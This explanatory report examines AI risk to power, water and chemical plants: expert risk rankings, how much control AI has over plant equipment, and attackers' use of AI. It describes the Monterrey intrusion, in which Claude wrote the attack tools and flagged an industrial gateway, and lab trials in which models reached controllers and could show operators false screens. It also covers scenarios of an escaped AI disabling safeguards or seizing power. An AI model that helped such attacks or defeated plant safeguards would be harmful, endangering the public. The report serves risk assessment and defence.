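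Until AI is self-sufficient, the electricity argument also counts against using pathogens, because a plague that killed everyone would leave nobody to run the power stations. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped AI that hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread bioweapons, and then gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. That plan works only if the robots can keep enough electricity flowing in the meantime. An AI that isn't self-sufficient would be more likely to last if it took a route that keeps people alive and working, such as taking over an AI company or slowly gaining influence over the economy.

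So the argument gives reason to think an AI is less likely to deliberately destroy a whole grid to gain power, but it does little to rule out a blackout that kills thousands.

### The earliest route may not be the worst

Infrastructure could still be the place where AI first does serious harm. An accident at a plant requires only that an installed model give a bad command and that nothing block it. The model doesn't have to be very capable, and nobody has to develop a weapon or deceive a company for years. But most such failures would do limited damage, because they would affect one plant or network and engineers could start repairs as soon as they noticed.

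Other routes to harm may have come first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts to explain their ratings of different AI risks. One expert cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Another estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The second expert gave no source for this wide range, but even 1,000 additional casualties would mean that AI weapons have already done serious harm by most definitions.

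A limited accident might also affect the risk from other routes. One expert thought AI developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, because the public and regulators would react against the industry. If that reaction led to stricter rules for all advanced AI, an early accident at a plant could reduce the danger from worse routes, but if governments only removed AI from water works, the risk from pathogens would stay the same.

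### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

The study covered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in another area, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, while in the other scenario they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The five risks with the highest average severity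 under business as usual were:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
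| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The severity scores are within 0.05 points of each other, so the order of these five means little. All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%).

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating a combined chance from these estimates, because they didn't ask about it and the risks are probably correlated. The calculation would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸), assuming the 18 risks are independent and each has exactly a 10% chance.

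They also acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and don't have track records as forecasters. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than good forecasters do. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas, which may be the ones that worry them most, and between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people instead of one million.

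The definition of catastrophe also covers harms of very different severity. One expert argued that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. By that reasoning, millions of small frauds together count as a catastrophe, as a pandemic does. For infrastructure, the scale lists "multiple countries without power" as an example of catastrophic damage. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal arguably fits that example, though it was far less severe than a million deaths.

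The bigger problem for the claim about infrastructure is that the study doesn't rank infrastructure damage separately. It is one of ten areas of harm that experts considered together when they rated each of the 24 risks. The earlier example of the town with too much chlorine in its water could fall under three of those risks, depending on the cause. It belongs under "lack of capability or robustness" if the water company's own model failed because a sensor drifted, under misalignment if an AI agent attacked the waterworks in pursuit of its own goals, and under weapons and cyberattacks if a gang used AI to break in. That last category also includes biological weapons, so its high ranking supports the case for pathogens as much as the case for infrastructure.

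The experts mentioned infrastructure in their comments on several risks. One expected that by 2030 AI systems could complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components supported national infrastructure without a fallback. A third, writing about fraud, gave a 5% chance of severe harm if someone used AI to manipulate an employee with privileged access to a hospital, grid or water system. But a fourth expected many narrow AI systems, including some that manage power grids, to cause smaller economic and social damage instead of one great disaster. Saeri and colleagues published only three to five comments for most risks, too few to show how common these views were.

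The study's industry ratings don't show how infrastructure compares with other routes to harm either. Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. But the study grouped telecommunications with publishing and film, and utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, so a power company got the same score as a furniture shop. Comparing the routes would require separate survey questions about AI that runs a plant, AI that attacks one, and AI that does harm elsewhere, all with the same death toll as the threshold.

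## How much control over plants and grids AI has been given

An installed AI system can do harm only through the equipment its operator lets it influence, and operators grant very different amounts of influence. The table lists these levels in order, using the earlier example of the waterworks that adds chlorine to a town's supply.

| Authority | What the AI does at the water works | What an error has to get past |
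|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts tomorrow's demand for water | The staff who decide how to use the forecast |
| Advising | Recommends a chlorine dose | The operator who can reject it |
| Choosing set points | Sends the controller a target dose, within limits that engineers have fixed | The fixed limits |
| Closing the loop | Drives the dosing pump itself | Alarms, interlocks and an operator who notices |
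| Changing limits or protective logic | Raises the maximum dose or rewrites the shutdown rule | Only the safeguards that the AI can't change |

The ladder ranks AI systems by what they can affect, not by how capable they are. A simple model that runs a pump ranks above a far more capable one that only drafts reports.

### Forecasts and plans

Grid operators mostly use AI for work that doesn't control equipment. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI to manage and plan their assets, and 54% to develop the grid. Only 23% reported using it in daily operations. CSIS's example of daily operations is load forecasting, which predicts demand but doesn't control equipment, so the share of operators that let AI control anything in real time is probably well below 23%.

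Many of the newer projects are also for planning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for interconnection, the process of connecting new power stations and large customers to the grid. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them for grid operations. In POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says that interconnection studies for data centres could run in minutes instead of months or years. A mistake in such a study could eventually overload a line, but engineers would usually have time to find the mistake before anyone connected the data centre.

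### Advice in the control room

Language models serve as assistants in grid control rooms, mostly in trials. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes one being tested by the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid. It helps staff handle requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators were testing the system's four agents one at a time in July 2025 because AI systems can make things up. CAISO planned to have the pilot available by December, and still called the work a pilot in its review of 2025.

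Other projects are at a similar stage. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, has put a demonstration online in which a language model explains alarms to control-room staff. The early version covers a single substation. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools that could help operators with decisions such as where to cut power during a wildfire. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the tests are run in the laboratory's own operations centre and that the researchers want to augment human oversight.

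Advice can still cause an accident if the operator follows it. OATI, which supplies California's pilot, acknowledges in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, describes how this might happen. A grid operator installs an assistant that looks up answers in manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of those documents, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The human operator is tired, short of time and facing many alarms, so he accepts the recommendation. Other software then reuses the false information, which delays the repair.

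The scenario is hypothetical. The operator keeps formal authority over the switch throughout, but he can use that authority only if he has the time and information to disagree.

Some AI may already control grid equipment directly. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening switches around it, so an AI system that does this acts directly on the grid unless a person approves each operation.

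RAND's researchers also found a danger that can arise even when no AI system holds much authority. In thousands of simulations of a power grid, they gave AI to more and more of its operators. The whole grid's performance began to decline because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to those actions. The finding comes only from simulations in a working paper, but real grids would also go through a long period in which only some operators have AI.

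### Set points within fixed limits

The best-known example of AI that acts without approval is the system that manages cooling in Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it gained that control. In 2016, the system only made recommendations, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They wanted the same savings without the manual work, and by 2018 the AI was sending its choices directly to the cooling plant. The operators asked for this change themselves, though in other cases competition may push companies to remove people from decisions.

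Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system discards any action whose predicted effects are too uncertain. It then selects the actions that use the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints. A separate control system at the data centre checks these actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls then take over.

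According to Gamble and Gao, the energy saving grew from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. They had kept the AI within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Even when an AI system already has direct control, therefore, people can give it more authority by relaxing its limits.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) covered the change, but its information came from Google's announcement. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers had already criticised Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving because it wasn't peer reviewed and others couldn't reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error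 which actions earn a reward. Google may have used ordinary predictive control instead, but either kind of system would have the same authority over the cooling.

Other companies and researchers have tried similar systems, with smaller savings in some cases:

- The reinforcement-learning survey describes live tests in two places, a university campus and a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. It treats them as field experiments and not as a lasting rollout.
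- *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports savings of 3% to 5.5% at a data centre in the tropics, and concludes that deep reinforcement learning is still at an early stage in production-scale data centres.
- *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites one production data centre that saved 14–21%.
- *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that the largest data centres have used related prediction models to adjust their cooling.

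AI can also affect the grid through customers' equipment. RAND describes systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that shift electricity use to cheaper hours. A virtual power plant coordinates thousands of thermostats, car chargers, batteries and solar panels as if they were one power station. CSIS cites a Department of Energy projection that virtual power plants could meet 10–20% of US peak demand by 2030. If AI coordinates many of them, it could influence a large share of the load even though no utility has put it in a control room. A bad command that would be harmless at one car charger could disturb the grid's frequency if sent to a million.

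### Direct control of valves

The longest-running documented case of direct AI control is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. On one distillation column, conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, had a reinforcement-learning system take over the adjustments.

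Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the process. The system first trained on a simulator that the team had built from plant data. Engineers sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain. For six months, it recommended valve settings and operators entered the ones they accepted. Only then did it start moving the valves itself. (*LC-Opt* (2025), which proposes a similar sequence for data centres, adds a "shadow mode" in which the AI receives live data but the plant only records its decisions.)

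The system ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 without anyone taking over manually or any product falling below standard. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year of testing, the system handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had been running for more than four years, and ENEOS reported no problems caused by the model. All of these results come from ENEOS, which runs the plant, and Yokogawa, which sells the system and sponsored Control Global's coverage.

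Even if the record is accurate, it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A model that caused a serious problem once every 16 months on average would still have about a 5% chance of going four years without one, so the record only makes failure rates above that level unlikely. Chemical plants aim for accident rates thousands of times lower, which nobody can demonstrate by watching one column, so most of the assurance has to come from the safeguards around the model.

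ENEOS kept those safeguards. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the AI off. But if they switch it off on this column, they presumably have to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, which used to require experienced staff. ENEOS said the retirement of such staff is a challenge for its industry, so this fallback could weaken over time.

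Yokogawa has since installed a larger system at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases after training them on a simulator. In the initial results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power, and operators intervened much less often. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system when they announced it in October 2025.

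Fadhili is closer than the rubber plant to what people fear about AI in infrastructure, because it processes fuel and the AI controls the core of a treatment unit. Its "agents" are reinforcement-learning programs that adjust a chemical process. They are very different from the language-model agents that attacked Hugging Face, which could write code, exchange messages and plan.

In the documented cases, the AI systems with direct control are narrow, and the systems with broad abilities only give advice. CISA and its partner agencies describe a similar division in their guidance, with predictive machine-learning models typically working in the layers of a plant closest to the equipment and language models typically working in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A narrow controller can make a dangerous mistake, but it cannot deceive an operator or copy itself to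 another site. The current deployments are therefore evidence about accidents, but they provide little evidence about a hostile AI with its own aims, which would need both broad abilities and direct access.

### Limits and protective logic

None of the deployments above lets AI rewrite a plant's safety limits or shutdown logic. CISA expects suppliers to offer more devices with AI features for "engineering and modifying control", and it already gives advice for plants where AI updates the control logic. It reports that some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. This task is close to a protective function, although CISA's list of uses includes both established and potential ones.

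AI can also influence operating limits that it has no permission to change. Grid operators have traditionally given each transmission line a fixed, cautious limit on how much power it may carry. CSIS describes AI tools that estimate the real limit from the weather, since wind cools a line and lets it carry more. The AI only makes a forecast, and the operator decides whether to raise the limit. But if the forecast is wrong, the line could overheat while every reading on the operator's screen is within its limit.

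Engineers might also use a language model to write code for a controller. Thapa and colleagues list code generation and troubleshooting as possible forms of "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval or documentation. If an engineer copies a chatbot's code into a safety controller, that code becomes part of the protective logic even though the chatbot never connects to the plant. Testing might catch a mistake in the code, but if it didn't, the plant's records would show only that an engineer made a change, not that AI was involved.

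### How good the evidence is

Most of the grid AI that operators have described publicly is used for forecasting, planning and advice. The survey, CSIS's own assessment and the pilot projects all suggest this, and they involve different organisations. CSIS also reports that grid operators are sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and prefer it in advisory roles. However, the survey relies on operators' own descriptions, and adoption may have increased since it was conducted.

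The evidence about industrial plants is weaker. It comes mostly from announcements by companies that want to sell or promote their systems, and nobody seems to have counted the unannounced cases. Yokogawa's claim that ENEOS was the first in the world to adopt reinforcement learning for direct control relies on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics, which would have missed any plant that did the same without publicising it. Companies also have little reason to publicise a trial that went badly. So direct control is probably rare, but a few public cases can't show how rare it is or how often it fails.

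Utilities also show early signs of depending on AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI found a risk in "growing dependency". A utility could become dependent even if it uses AI only for forecasts and advice.

### Why access to the safeguards matters most

The danger depends on both a system's place on the ladder and how many of the plant's safeguards the AI can affect. Engineers can estimate how much the number of safeguards matters with layer-of-protection analysis, their usual method of multiplying failure probabilities.

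In an illustrative plant, pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years. The operator fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. The table compares this plant with two versions that have AI.

| Plant | Calculation (accidents per year) | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | 1 million years |
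| AI causes ten times as many upsets but can't affect the safeguards | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| AI causes no extra upsets but misleads the operator and disables the safety system | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The AI that controls the process badly makes accidents ten times as likely, while the one that controls it well but can defeat two safeguards makes them a thousand times as likely. Even at one accident per plant every thousand years, a country with a thousand such plants would have about one a year.

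The last row assumes that the AI defeats both safeguards every time. If the chance of this is only 1% in any upset, perhaps because one faulty sensor reading corrupts both the display and the safety system, the accident rate is still about 11 times as high as without AI. About nine tenths of those accidents come from this shared failure rather than from the safeguards failing independently.

A hostile AI would be worse than the table suggests, because it wouldn't have to wait ten years for an upset. It could cause one itself and try again if the relief valve worked. A typical relief valve is a useful last layer of protection because pressure pushes it open against a spring, so there is no software for an AI to change. But many kinds of infrastructure have no equivalent. A relief valve can't detect too much chlorine in drinking water, and the relays that protect a power grid are often programmable.

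Letting AI move a valve within fixed limits is safer than letting it both prepare the operator's display and adjust the safety system, even though moving the valve gives it more direct control of the process. ENEOS's principle that the AI should never be the only safety barrier is a good start. A stricter test is whether any single fault or stolen password in the AI system could affect more than one barrier.

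Thapa and colleagues examine this problem for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as language models and the agents that use them. They screened 250 publications and kept 226 to study what AI enables attackers and defenders to do, how attackers can get in through data and suppliers, how failures spread between systems, who is really in control during an emergency, and whether organisations can respond. They recommend "bounded deployment", which restricts an AI system's permissions and connections, requires human approval at certain points, and provides a way to undo its actions. They also want operators to measure the whole time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour until someone contains it, since an alarm that sounds in one second doesn't help much if approval for a shutdown takes an hour.

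The review by Thapa and colleagues also shows where research is thin. They assigned 157 publications to the new abilities of attackers and defenders, but only 40 to control in an emergency and 23 to the spread of failures (a publication could count more than once). They warn that these counts don't measure how often incidents happen. Still, the counts suggest that researchers know much less about how people lose control of AI inside a plant than about AI in cyberattack and defence.

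### Guidance and law

CISA and its partner agencies in six other countries published their guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. Its firmest advice is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For AI in general, the agencies advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also recommend that operators:

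- keep a way to return each process to ordinary automation or manual control
- decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before the plant stops using it
- record the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's
- send data out of the plant to the AI, instead of giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network

Sending data only outward works well for forecasts and advice, and it would prevent an AI system from reaching the safeguards. But a system that controls a valve has to send commands back in, so operators can't fully follow this guidance where the risk is greatest.

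The ENEOS and Google systems follow much of this approach, although no person approves each action. The guidance, which isn't binding, allows this because it tells operators only to "limit" unsupervised control. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly deal with office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They also warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Operators should therefore ask suppliers what AI a product contains and insist on being able to turn it off. Otherwise, a utility could acquire AI through a routine equipment purchase without deciding to adopt it.

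The European Union has binding rules, but they don't apply yet. The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A system whose failure could poison a town's water would probably count as a safety component, but a demand forecast is unlikely to. These duties were due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, including infrastructure, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their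 own safety laws.

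## What attackers using AI have done to industrial systems

Attackers can use AI against a water company even if the company keeps AI out of its own controls. By early December 2026, investigators had good evidence that hackers were using commercial AI models to look for ways into industrial systems. Hackers also did physical damage that year, but nobody had publicly shown that AI contributed to it.

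### Sabotage before AI

Hackers damaged industrial equipment long before language models could help them. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. Another attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

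Western governments blame both blackouts on Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group. Sandworm has repeatedly targeted Ukraine's grid during the war, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, and Poland suspects it of attacking Polish energy infrastructure in late 2025.

So a state with skilled staff and months to prepare could black out a region for a few hours. AI could make attacks like these more common by letting less skilled people carry them out, or it could make them more severe. Almost all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about the first possibility.

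### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case of AI helping an attacker towards industrial controls comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to help study the intrusion at the city's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

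The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program, which Claude revised during the intrusion whenever something failed. Dragos thinks this reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

The attacker had not originally planned to target industrial systems. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the industrial systems. Claude had received no information about industrial systems, but it identified what the server was for and rated it a valuable target. It tried to get past the login and failed, which Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* attributes to the utility's decent passwords. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached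 the controls.

A person directed the operation. The attacker was looking for data to steal, learned from Claude that the network included industrial systems, and then told Claude to attack them. Claude gave the attacker a new target but did not choose it for its own reasons.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. AI's role is much clearer because the investigators had the scripts. OpenAI also confirmed that the attacker had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise material from the hacked systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. OpenAI banned the accounts.

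Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits from its advice that preventive measures are no longer enough. It also concluded that current models add no new ways to attack industrial equipment and that some of the public discussion had amplified fear and hype. Those conclusions are more credible because they don't help Dragos sell anything.

### The US warning of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for a widely used family of Siemens controllers. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists energy, water, chemicals, food, manufacturing and commercial buildings as the main targets.

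This goes further than Monterrey in that the agencies report hackers reading data from controllers and writing data to them, possibly to test their tools or prepare for later attacks. Some of the threatened controller models are built for safety functions, so an attack might defeat a plant's safeguards as well as its main controls.

The agencies don't report that any plant stopped or that anyone was hurt. They think the hackers were studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes the hackers as unidentified. The agencies also don't explain how they know AI wrote the scripts. They may have good evidence they can't publish, but outsiders can't check it, although outsiders can check some of the Monterrey findings.

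TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* overstated the warning. Its headline said hackers were using the malware "to hit US critical infrastructure at an unprecedented scale", but the agencies described preparation and made no such claim about scale.

A separate US warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), does identify the attackers. It was first published in April and updated on 22 July, and it covers controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other companies. Help Net Security reports that hackers in that campaign copied files from controllers and changed the readings on operators' screens. The August warning doesn't name Iran, so it isn't enough on its own to show that Iranian hackers have used AI against controllers.

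### The attacks that disrupted water and power

The first known attack in a wave against US water systems hit Minnesota on 26 July 2026, four days after that update. Ynetnews, citing The Telegraph, reports that the attacks caused flooding and pressure loss in some places and that some authorities told residents to boil their water. The targets included about 30 community water systems in Minnesota.

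Reports differ on how far the attacks spread. The Telegraph counted 12 affected states, while Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported disruption in at least seven. Both could be right if hackers got into some systems without disrupting them.

The attribution to Iran is plausible but not official. The FBI at first blamed only "malicious cyber actors", and unnamed US officials later told reporters that the attacks seemed to have come from Tehran.

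In the same month, hackers forced a small British power plant offline for four days. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but didn't name the plant. The Telegraph claimed that Iran was responsible. The plant was so small that its loss had no noticeable effect on the national supply, and a government source called it "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity.

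AI may have had no part in the water attacks or the British plant shutdown. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed either to AI. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told the publication that nothing had been released about how the attack on the plant happened, so outsiders can't rule out AI, but they have no reason to count the shutdown as an AI attack.

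In October, hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. According to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, they manipulated it to spoil food and start fires. A broader wave of attacks hit Europe in November.

The evidence of a link to AI is stronger in this case, but still incomplete. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reports on research by Recorded Future, a company that has tracked an Iranian state-backed hacking group known as GreenJuliett or CyberAv3ngers for about nine months. The group has apparently set up software that gives it access to several AI models at once. Recorded Future also saw computers that probably belong to the group communicating with servers that host Claude. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to research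 industrial equipment and write scripts. The group now seems to be making AI a regular part of its operations.

Recorded Future thinks the group or an affiliate is likely behind the European attacks. But it hasn't independently connected the group's computers to the attacks on refrigeration, or established whether AI played any role in them. Having AI tools doesn't show that the group used them in a particular attack.

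### Booz Allen's laboratory trials

In a laboratory test, researchers can at least be sure that AI carried out the attack. In October 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, published results from an isolated test site it had built in Chantilly, Virginia, to resemble a factory. The site had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen divided the network into zones, as a working factory would.

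The company gave the models the boundaries of the networks and general directions, but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives the company set. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. A model also gained access to a gateway that already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller the model had identified. According to its output, the model could send those controllers commands while making the operators' screens show false information.

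An operator is unlikely to correct a problem that the screen hides, and the model did take over a screen in the test. However, *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that the remark about false information was the model's own inference, and that the test didn't show falsified measurements deceiving a real operator.

According to the Greek outlet Infocom, firewalls, network separation and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local-control setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another method or route, so a single obstacle usually delayed the attack rather than ending it. The delay helps only if someone notices and responds before the intruder finishes.

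The trials show that a model can do most of the technical work of an attack. They don't show what it would do unsupervised, because people approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. They also don't show that it could cause a disaster, since moving a robotic arm a short distance in a controlled test is very different from destroying equipment or injuring someone. A real plant may also have mechanical safeguards that no network command can bypass.

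Booz Allen built the factory, chose the objectives and didn't name the two models. It calls the results preliminary, and no outside group has replicated them. The company also has a commercial interest in the threat. In September, Booz Allen (2026) announced a product to counter autonomous AI attackers, along with a report claiming that a leading model could take full control of a network without human guidance. A favourable setting could have made the models look more capable than they would be at an ordinary plant, though none of this means that the trials were wrong.

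### Frenos's trials of attack plans

Frenos, another security company, tested whether models could plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Frenos gave each model information about the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the objective. The model had to put the steps together, and the researchers then used a simulation to check whether the plan would work.

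The results varied greatly. An open-weight model is one that its developer has released for others to download and run.

| Model | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

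The open-weight result of 36.2% may matter as much as the scores near 90%. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and ban accounts, as OpenAI did after Monterrey, but it can't ban someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

A model with a low success rate can still produce a good attack plan if it is run enough times. If each attempt is independent and has an 18% chance of producing a good plan, there is an 86% chance that ten attempts will produce at least one (1 − 0.82¹⁰). Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos measured both whether a model ever found a working path and how often it did.

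But the attacker still has to know which of the ten plans is the good one. Frenos had a simulator to check them. An attacker without one would need an expert to judge the plans, or would have to try them on the real plant, where each failed attempt could alert the defenders. Failed attempts can also do damage, because unexpected commands can disrupt sensitive industrial systems.

Frenos acknowledges that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. It also says the study doesn't show that AI can find targets by itself or carry out attacks without human direction. But its researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software around the models could have improved their scores. The company hasn't named the models, so nobody else can repeat the test on the same ones.

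*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in a further test, Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

### Is knowledge of the process the scarce ingredient?

Destructive attacks are rare, and a common explanation is that hackers know how to get into a plant but not how to break it. Many controllers don't check who sent a command, so an intruder who reaches one can often change something. But serious damage requires process knowledge, which means understanding the physical process and what would push it outside safe limits. People usually learn this by working in an industry for years.

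Help Net Security supports this argument with a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary hacks of office computers, and only a handful reached the machinery. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The company that handled the response blames a group directed by the Iranian state. Another attacker wrote ZionSiphon, malware to sabotage Israeli water plants, but a coding error made it delete itself. Its function for raising the chlorine level wouldn't have worked anyway.

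The sabotage program fast16, parts of which date from 2005, is among the attacks that required the most expertise. It secretly corrupted the results of engineering simulations, including some of nuclear explosions. Whoever wrote it must have understood weapon design far better than most hackers do.

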